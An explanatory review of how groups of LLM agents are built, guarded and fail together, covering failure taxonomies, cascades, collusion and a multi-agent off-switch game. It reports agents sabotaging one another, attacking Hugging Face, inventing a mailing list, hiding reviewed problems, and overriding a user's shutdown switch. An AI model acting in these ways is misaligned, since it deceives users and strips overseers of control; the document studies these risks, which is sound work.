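# Guardrails, Information Sharing and Orchestration Among LLM Agents: Effects on Coordination and Systemic Risk

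## How groups of LLM agents are built and how they fail together

A large language model (LLM) is an AI program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until it has finished its task. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one agent's actions can depend on those of the others. Such systems already write software and search it for security flaws, and they can fail in ways that a single agent cannot. How well they work depends partly on their builders' choices about which agent, if any, directs the others, what information the agents share, and what safeguards limit them.

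Deliberately built groups of agents are still rare in industry. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found many organisations with several agents but none that deliberately connected agents across business functions. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding tools start worker agents to do parts of a job in parallel. Agents acting for different employees can also interact by accident when they edit the same document, calendar or codebase.

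### One agent and its loop

The model only reads and writes text. Reid and colleagues divide the software around it into a harness and a scaffold. The harness repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to other services.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of an agent's loop in its developer documentation. Someone asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a program. On its first turn, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the relevant files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

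A bare model keeps no memory between calls (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*), so the surrounding software has to supply the history each time. In the notation of Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*), an agent with history $h_t$ chooses an action $a_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the new history is $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$, where $\oplus$ means "append". When the history nears the model's limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit details from early in the job.

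In a group of agents built this way, a message from another agent enters the history much as a search result or a test log does, and nothing in the basic loop marks the message as true or authorised. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

### Who directs whom

Suppose a firm has five agents and wants a report on the heat pump market, with sections on sales, prices, competitors, regulation and the outlook. It could use any of the five arrangements that Kim and colleagues compared. In three of them, the agents work alone or as equals. The other two, the hub and the hybrid, have an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

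| Arrangement | Who can send to whom | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody to send to | One agent researches and writes all five parts in turn; the other four stay idle |
| Independent agents | Each agent to a program that joins the outputs | Each agent writes one part alone, and the program pastes the parts together |
| Hub with workers | The orchestrator to each worker, and back | The orchestrator hands out four parts, reviews the drafts, writes the outlook and assembles the report |
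| Peer-to-peer | Every agent to every other | All five circulate drafts and argue over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | The hub's links plus some between workers | The orchestrator still assigns and assembles, but the agent on prices can ask the agent on sales for figures |

These arrangements differ in how they handle conflicts between two parts of the report. For example, the sales figures might count pumps shipped while the price figures cover only pumps installed. A single agent has both in one history and may notice the mismatch. Independent agents cannot, because Kim and colleagues designed the step that joins their work to compare nothing, so that this arrangement would measure the effect of parallel work alone. An orchestrator reads both drafts and can catch the mismatch, but if it has misunderstood the client's request, it passes that misunderstanding to all four workers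 in their instructions. Peers can catch the mismatch in discussion if one of them raises it.

Kim and colleagues reported overhead relative to a single agent of 58% for independent agents, 263% for peer-to-peer, 285% for the hub and 515% for the hybrid. The number of links between agents is a poor guide to overhead, since the hub had slightly more overhead than peer-to-peer even though a hub with four workers has four links and a group of five peers has ten.

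Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing the agents' activities. Coordination succeeds when the agents' actions fit together well enough to complete the group's task. For example, five agents could exchange many drafts and still deliver two chapters on prices and none on regulation.

### What the agents can pass to one another

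A shared channel is any place where one agent can leave information that another reads. The most obvious is the direct message, which has a known sender, recipient and arrival time. Even a direct message can lose information. For example, in Anthropic's toolkit a subagent (a worker that another agent starts) returns only its final response, which keeps the main agent's history short but means it doesn't receive the worker's evidence.

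Shared memory is a store of notes that agents write and later read. Its particular hazard is repeated summarising. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how only the conclusion survives after enough rounds. The next agent then treats that conclusion as fact. For example, "heat-pump sales fell 4%, according to one undated trade blog" becomes "heat-pump sales fell 4%".

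Forums are open to the whole group, so an agent can read posts not addressed to it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings.

Agents can also influence one another without messages, through traces in a shared environment, such as an edited file, a calendar entry or a changed price. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work in parallel on one codebase, where they produced a 100,000-line program that translates source code into machine instructions. In a shared codebase, each edit can become another agent's starting point. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), which analyzes 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, treats messages,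 file writes and file reads as separate timed links, so it includes file activity that a log of messages alone would miss.

### Where the safeguards act

A guardrail is any safeguard that limits what an agent may do, say, receive or reach. Some guardrails act inside the planning step. Developers train dispositions into a model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and these stay with the model in any system that uses it. A rule in the prompt ("give a source for every figure") acts at the same step, but it is only text in the history, so summarizing the history can delete it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that its software reinserts with every request.

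Input and output filters check the start and end of a run, so much of what passes between agents in a group can go unchecked. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its agent toolkit, explains that the input filter runs only for the first agent in a chain and the output filter only for the agent that produces the final answer. If an orchestrator runs the heat-pump report, those filters cover the client's request and the finished text but none of the messages between the orchestrator and the four workers. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to any tool that has side effects.

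When a model requests a tool, the harness checks the request against the operator's permission rules before running it. A refusal blocks the action but doesn't change the agent's goal. In Anthropic's toolkit, the agent receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Isolation limits what an agent's action can affect once it runs. OpenAI uses sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what code can run and whether it can affect the outside world. In most training and testing, the company also intends to keep agents isolated from one another. This failed in July 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

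Human approval also comes just before the action. The run pauses, saves its state and waits for a person to accept or reject the step. In OpenAI's toolkit, this works even when the request comes from an agent deep inside the workflow. But Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a stream of requests stop scrutinising them and approve by reflex.

A check on messages happens when one agent's output becomes another's observation, and can be as simple as a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues imagine a chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent. The request, written in free text, leaves out the departure airport, so the booking agent guesses and books a flight from the wrong city. With a form, the empty field would halt the booking and trigger a question back. Software can also test whether a number falls in a plausible range, or a second model can judge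 whether a message makes sense. Any point at which something checks one agent's output before others rely on it is a verification step.

Budgets and automatic stops apply across many passes of the loop and do not inspect the content of each pass. An operator can cap turns, money or the number of agents running at once. Anthropic's spending cap covers the main agent and its subagents. Once the group reaches the cap, no new subagent can start and background subagents stop. Spending can still go slightly over the cap because the software can calculate a response's cost only after the response arrives. Stopping a group takes more care than stopping one agent, because if an orchestrator shuts down and the stop signal doesn't reach its workers, they may keep running without an orchestrator.

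Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who can install these measures. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may operate under common rules, or there may be no central authority.

### Failing together

Systemic risk is the risk that the whole group fails because of its structure and the way its members interact. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) define an emergent systemic risk as one that tests of a single model cannot reveal, that comes from the structure and dynamics of the interaction, and that makes the system as a whole less safe, less reliable or less accountable. Their framework is conceptual, and they left experiments for later. In their account, topology, the pattern of who can send information to whom, involves a tradeoff. Dense links let agents coordinate fast but also let errors spread fast, while sparse links slow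 the spread but make it harder for the group to correct itself.

In a cascade, a failure spreads because agents act on one another's faulty outputs. One happened in 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue long projects together. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 then told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contacts, while several people repeatedly told them that the file had never existed.

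In a common-cause failure, several agents fail at once because they share a model, a prompt or an environment, rather than because a failure spread from one agent to another. Anthropic saw a harmless case when it had 30 agents, all running the same model, build a computer game. The agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code) with the same name. Testing one agent would not have revealed the problem, because the name was sensible and caused a conflict only when several agents chose it.

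Cascades and common causes need different remedies. A verification step can stop a cascade, but it may do little about a common cause if the checker runs on the same model as the agents it checks. Cutting the channels between agents does nothing about a common cause either. Mixing models from different companies helps with a common cause, but the invented list spread through the AI Village group even though, as Reid and colleagues note, that group was already mixed. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes a similar distinction for harmful behaviour. It may pass from agent to agent, or some feature of a place that many agents visit may trigger it in all of them.

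Small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose the heat-pump report goes through ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at any step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so the report goes wrong about 40% of the time. With twenty steps, only 36% of reports come out right. If a check after each step catches and repairs four errors in five, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time.

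The assumption that steps fail independently is weak. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed first plan was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Failures with a common cause can make a chain more reliable overall. If all ten steps fail on exactly the same 5% of jobs, the chain succeeds 95% of the time, compared with about 60% if they fail independently. Common causes do harm when a group relies on agreement. Three agents that each err independently 5% of the time, and settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote, get it wrong in about 0.7% of cases ($3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3$). If they always err together, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, no better than a single agent. Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and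 estimates of how far they amplify errors depend on the measure used. Kim and colleagues found amplification of about 1.1 to 1.3 times when they compared rates of failed tasks, and about 4 to 17 times when they estimated extra work from the agents' logs.

People who study these systems disagree about how to prevent such failures. Some think good design contains most of them, because structured messages, verification steps, narrow permissions and well-placed automatic stops can keep one agent's error from spreading to the group. Bisconti and colleagues, and Anderson, hold that interaction creates failures no single agent has, so a group of individually safe agents can still be unsafe. Others favor better models and fewer agents. Anthropic's finding that some newer models coordinate better supports this view, as do the tests in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, where one model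 working alone did better than two sharing the job.

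## The case that good design contains failures

Many engineers who build groups of agents attribute failures to ordinary design faults, such as a vague task, a handoff with a missing field or a missing check. In February 2026, Davis wrote on the blog of GitHub, which sells a coding assistant, that "most multi-agent workflow failures come down to missing structure, not model capability." If that is right, improving the structure should make failures rarer even with the same models.

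In one of Davis's examples, an agent closes a bug report that another agent has just opened. Neither agent has malfunctioned, but each has made assumptions about what the other was doing, and nothing in the system made them state those assumptions. Davis would have agents exchange messages in a fixed format, like the travel-request form described earlier, and end each step with one action from a short list. An agent told only to "help the team take action" on a bug report could reasonably close it, assign it, escalate it or leave it alone. If the list allows only four actions (ask for more information, assign the report, close it as a duplicate, do nothing), software can catch anything else and make the agent try again.

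These checks cover form more than content. An agent that closes a report as a duplicate of report 412 passes the check even if report 412 describes a different bug. Davis also gives no failure rates from before and after the checks were added, so evidence of their effect has to come from elsewhere.

### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (full logs of runs) from seven software frameworks for building groups of agents. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general office-type work. Human experts read 150 of the traces closely and listed the faults they saw. This list became the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories.

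| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
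| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking little or nothing; checking wrongly |

"Misalignment" here means only that agents are poorly coordinated with one another. In one trace, an agent managing a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it on to the supervising agent, which never requested it and kept trying to log in with the wrong format. In a typical verification failure, a chess program passed review because its code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

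Would other people apply the list in the same way? Cemri and colleagues had annotators label 15 traces independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.88. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, that means they agreed on 94% of labels. This is high, though 15 traces is a small sample. An LLM labelled the full set, so the percentages in the table are a model's estimates. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, several LLM judges disagreed about the detailed causes of the same failures, which is some reason for caution. But those judges saw only the final response and the correct answer rather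 than a full trace.

A list drawn from 150 traces probably includes every broad category of failure, but it may miss unusual failures, which can still be serious. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a separate taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs. A random 50 of those runs were enough to find every broad category, but finding 99% of the finest labels took 2,000. Poor information sharing was among the rarest of these labels.

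### What redesign fixed

Cemri and colleagues also tried some repairs, which come closer to testing the view's prediction. One was on ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, with agents playing executives, programmers and testers. The product chief had been ending discussions before the group had dealt with all the requirements, so they rewrote the roles to let only the senior agent in a conversation end it. With the same model and the same requests, the share of programs that worked rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. They also turned ChatDev's stages, which normally run once, into a loop that ended only when the technology chief confirmed that the program had satisfied its reviews, or when the loop reached a limit on rounds. In that version, 40.6% of the programs worked.

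The results move in the direction this view predicts, but the test had 32 programs, so these percentages represent 8, 11 and 13 successes, and a gap of five successes could be partly luck. On AG2, another framework, a clearer prompt raised scores on mathematics problems by about five percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new division of roles helped about as much with GPT-4o but hardly at all with GPT-4. The benefit of a structure can therefore depend on the model used in it, which makes it harder to treat the two separately.

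After the better ChatDev redesign, 19 of the 32 programs still failed. Cemri and colleagues conclude that these failures need more thorough solutions than the ones they tried. They may be right, but the same failures would be expected if the models were the bottleneck. The view that good design contains failures risks becoming unfalsifiable if every remaining failure counts as an undiscovered design fault.

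### Anthropic's research system

Developers' accounts of their own products describe bigger systems doing real work, but the companies chose the tests and are selling the products.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an orchestrator with workers, which Anthropic calls a lead agent and subagents. Suppose a user wants the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large US firms. The system works as follows:

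1. The lead agent analyses the request, makes a plan and saves the plan to memory, in case its own history grows too long.
2. It starts several subagents, each with a separate history and a part of the job, such as a batch of companies.
3. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether there are gaps. If there are, it can start more subagents.
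5. A citation agent goes through the result and matches claims to sources.

Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, quotes the main results. A group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The group found the board members, while the single agent, which searched one step at a time, did not. Single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as a chat, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times what a single agent used.

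Some of the gain may have come from reading more rather than from good structure. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing test, and it describes the group of agents largely as a way to use more tokens than one agent's history can hold. This is an advantage of the design, but it isn't evidence that clear roles prevent errors.

Anthropic's account of its early problems is better evidence that good design contains failures. At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic changed the prompts so that each subagent received an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and tools, and clear boundaries. It also gave the lead agent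 rules for matching the number of subagents to the difficulty of the question. These changes repaired the specification, the category with the largest share of failures in MAST. Anthropic thought the multi-agent pattern was a poor fit at the time for tasks with many dependencies between agents, such as most programming.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried programming with multiple agents anyway. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described the results in January 2026. The first version had no orchestrator. Agents of equal status read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before writing to it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and some wrote to the file without a lock. Twenty agents got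 through about as much work as two or three.

Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected any update based on an out-of-date copy of the file. This was more reliable, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on without progress.

The version that worked had separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Workers each took a task, finished it and submitted the result without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Hundreds of agents running this way for close to a week wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Lin wrote in a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that Cursor never meant the browser for outside use and expected imperfections in the code. The line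 count reflects how long the agents kept working together and is weak evidence of how well the browser works.

This is probably the clearest case of a change in structure fixing a failing group, although Lin reports no controlled comparison. It also suggests that more structure isn't always better. Cursor had added an integrator agent to control quality and resolve conflicts between workers' changes, but removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved. The workers could handle the conflicts themselves. Lin also found that model choice mattered a lot on very long jobs, where GPT-5.2 stayed focused better than Claude Opus 4.5, and that prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software.

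Separate roles may help so much because they keep each agent's history short. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports this explanation from Cursor, based on a later version of the system that strictly separates planners from the workers who write code. A lone agent has to keep both the overall goal and the current detail in its history, and it drifts. If so, the structure compensates for a weakness of the models, and its value could shrink as they improve.

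### Coordination as a separate layer

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) want to turn such lessons into predictions. They start from the claim that multi-agent systems fail 41% to 87% of the time "in production", but those figures are the rates at which the frameworks Cemri and colleagues studied failed benchmark tasks. They object that engineers cannot use MAST to predict which of its 14 failures to expect from a planned system.

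They propose to write down how agents coordinate in a specification of its own, separate from the models and from the information the agents can reach. It has seven parts:

- the agents, and the form of their inputs and outputs
- who can send messages to whom
- who decides what
- when agents act, for example in rounds or whenever a message arrives
- how the system combines their outputs
- when work stops
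- what happens when an agent fails to answer, answers in the wrong form or keeps disagreeing

Two groups writing the heat-pump report could have identical links between agents but differ in the third part, if an orchestrator settles disputes over the sales figures in one group and a vote settles them in the other. Specifying the parts separately lets an engineer change one, hold everything else fixed and observe the effect.

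Holding information fixed matters because a group with more tool calls or longer histories than the single agent it competes with may owe its advantage to the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take this objection from Ao and colleagues, and Anthropic's 90.2% figure is open to it.

For their own test, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran five arrangements on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search, and could see past market prices. The questions resolved after the model's training data ended. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

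$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$$

UNC is the uncertainty of the questions, which is 0.249 for every arrangement. REL is calibration error, which is low if events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. RES measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better.

| Arrangement | Brier score | REL | RES | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
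| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, answers combined | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The market price alone scored 0.152, so none of the groups beat it. The differences between arrangements were too small to establish with 100 questions. None of the ten pairwise comparisons reached the usual 5% significance level, or the stricter 0.5% level required for ten comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would confirm that discussion until agreement is worse than the rest.

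They made a prediction for each of the five arrangements in advance and count three as upheld, one of them only partly. Their clearest miss was expecting the orchestrator's final review to produce well-calibrated forecasts. The orchestrator's calibration error was the second highest of the five, and it cost three times as much as the independent agents and did no better. The experiment tested one model on one type of task, and a forecasting question may give an orchestrator little to divide up. Kim and colleagues' comparison of 260 configurations covers more varied work. Still, with the model fixed, changing the structure made only a modest difference here, and the structure engineers most often recommend was not the one that helped.

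### From a list of faults to a cure

Even if its taxonomy were perfect, MAST would show only which faults appear in failed runs, not which faults caused the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both successful and failed runs of another system. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in well over half of the successful runs and well over half of the failed ones. Incorrect verification was much more common in failed runs (66%) than in successful ones (14%). Repeating steps is the most common single mode in MAST, so an engineer who addressed the most frequent faults first would start with one that may be fairly harmless. The verification result is more useful, but it is still a correlation, because a hard task could cause errors by both the agents doing the work and the agent checking it.

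A failed run can also contain several faults, so fixing one may not rescue it. Suppose 40 of 100 failed runs contain a bad check, and 30 of those 40 also began with a bad specification that would have made them fail anyway. Perfect checking would then rescue only 10 runs. Measuring how much a repair helps requires making it and running the system again, as Cemri and colleagues did with ChatDev. This seldom happens. Qi and colleagues conclude from their survey of the field that failures are hard to trace to a cause and that systems rarely change their structure in response to a diagnosis.

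A new structure can also introduce its own faults. MAST was based on systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private state, as they might if they belonged to different people. Three MAST failure modes, including step repetition and loss of the conversation history, have no counterpart in this setting, but new ones appear, such as agents failing to discover another agent's useful ability.

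The checks are still useful. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three categories to three places to put a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

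## The case that interaction creates failures no single agent has

A safety property composes if a group is sure to have it whenever every member has it. Having no access to a payment system composes, because if no agent can reach the system, the group can't either. Not overloading a website doesn't compose. Five agents researching heat pumps might each stay under a limit of 100 requests a minute to a manufacturer's website that crashes at 300. Each agent would pass a test of that limit, but their combined requests can still crash the website.

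Anderson thinks many important safety properties work like the request limit. A group can be hard to correct or monitor even when each member is easy to correct and monitor, and it can have dangerous capabilities that no member has. An engineer could correctly reply that a cap on the group's total requests would keep the website from being overloaded. The two views overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether designers can know which caps to set before watching the whole group run.

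### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy by 44 researchers, is the fullest statement of this view. It sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the trained pair failed in 31. Each model had learned its rule, and either rule works if everyone follows it.

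In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be improved for some of them without making any of them worse off. Overfishing is a standard example. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which LLM agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Anderson describes a harsher example from Anthropic, in which agents sharing a codebase had instructions to convert it to different programming languages and often escalated to sabotaging one another.

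Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete or check each other. Selling agents might keep prices high together, or an agent reviewing another's work might hide the problems it finds.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that clashes with what other people want.

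They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may gain by hiding them | Two negotiating agents bluff and miss a deal that suited both |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group | A false claim passes from agent to agent |
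| Selection pressures | Training or customers reward bad behaviour | Users choose whichever agent bargains most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in feedback loops | The 2010 "flash crash" in US financial markets |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make ones they can't take back | A Soviet system built to guarantee nuclear retaliation |
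| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | Moderation bots that each filter posts and together shift users' politics |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new openings | A malicious message that copies itself through a network |

Emergent agency is the most distinctive factor on the list, and it had the least evidence behind it. Hammond and colleagues offered a case study for every other factor, but in February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among LLM agents. Under their fairly demanding definition, a behaviour is emergent if the group shows it and no member does. An accumulation of individual contributions doesn't count, so the crashed website would not qualify.

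### When each agent accepts an off switch and the group does not

Corrigibility is the property of letting people correct an agent or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible together. Their work builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a single agent. The agent has a plan worth $u$ to its user, but it doesn't know $u$, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the user decide. A user who never errs approves the plan if $u$ is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth the average of $\max(u, 0)$. That is at least as much as acting at once (the average of $u$) or switching off (0), so the agent loses nothing by waiting.

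Real users make mistakes. In the model, the user approves the plan with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta} + 1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic user. The agent is corrigible if waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off:

$$E[\pi(u)\,u] \ge \max\{E[u],\, 0\}$$

If the agent's beliefs about $u$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent waits exactly when $|\mu| \le \sigma^2/2\beta$. So it waits if it is unsure enough about its plan, and stops waiting if it is confident or expects the user to choose badly.

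When there are several agents, the best choice for one can depend on what the others do. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. Their definition for groups uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and if no equilibrium contains an agent that would do better by acting or switching off than by waiting.

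In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so together they are worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The limit for waiting is then 0.5, so each agent is only just corrigible on its own. For each pair of choices, the table shows agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

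| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When both agents are waiting, Agent 1 expects 0.39 and could get 0.41 by launching its campaign, so it launches. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither agent then gains by changing its choice alone, and this is the only equilibrium, although both expected more when both were waiting. Each launches because waiting would leave the manager free to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

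Whether individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group depends on how the values of their actions combine. Once agent 2 has acted, agent 1 needs to consider only what its own campaign adds, $z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2$, where $f$ is the value of running both. It waits if $z$ passes the single-agent test. If the values add up, $z$ equals $u_1$ and agent 2 drops out of the calculation, so any number of individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group. In the advertising example, $z = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is above the test's limit of 0.16 for that variance, so agent 1 won't wait.

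Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as a knife-edge, which is a little strong. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, for instance, an agent with a mean of 0.40 moves to 0.55, past the limit of 0.5, but an agent with a mean of 0.20 moves only to 0.35 and keeps waiting. Agents well below the limit can therefore tolerate some interaction.

The model also assumes that the two agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which stay fixed. It assumes one user, who knows the true values. Acting means overriding the user's switch, so the problem disappears if the agents can't do that, for example because the software refuses to launch any campaign without approval.

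The definition of a corrigible group is also strict. In a simpler game from an earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' cyber-defence agents score 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but the group counts as incorrigible because both acting is one too. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already found special cases in which the right beliefs make a group's agents corrigible. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee. Nobody has established empirically how often LLM agents would pre-empt each other like this.

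### A biased group of unbiased agents

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 to 200 LLM agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from the same list, such as letters of the alphabet. They earned a reward if the names matched and a penalty if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a shared name without a central coordinator.

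Over many runs, some names won much more often than others, even in cases where a single agent choosing with no history showed no preference. If nothing had favoured one name over another, each would have won about equally often.

Agents whose first choices show no bias can still form a biased group. Suppose agents pick A and B equally often at first but, after a mismatch, switch to A slightly more often than to B. Over many rounds, this difference would compound until the group settled on A. A preference between letters is harmless, but the same process could affect anything that agents pick up from one another. The bias may not belong only to the group, though, since a single agent given a made-up history of mismatches would also show it.

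### Organisations that behave worse than their members

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran the same model as a single agent and as an organisation of agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, in scenarios based on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a scenario based on Countrywide Financial's discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender, where misinformation drew more views, and a policy for treating possible sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

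For the consultancy, an LLM scored the proposals against principles from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues could count the misinformation the software recommended and the sepsis cases it missed, so they didn't need a judge.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, scoring 2.92 points lower on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and were more common from single agents. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organisations, also scored the organisations lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave organisations 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the LLM judge gave them 0.42 and 0.85.

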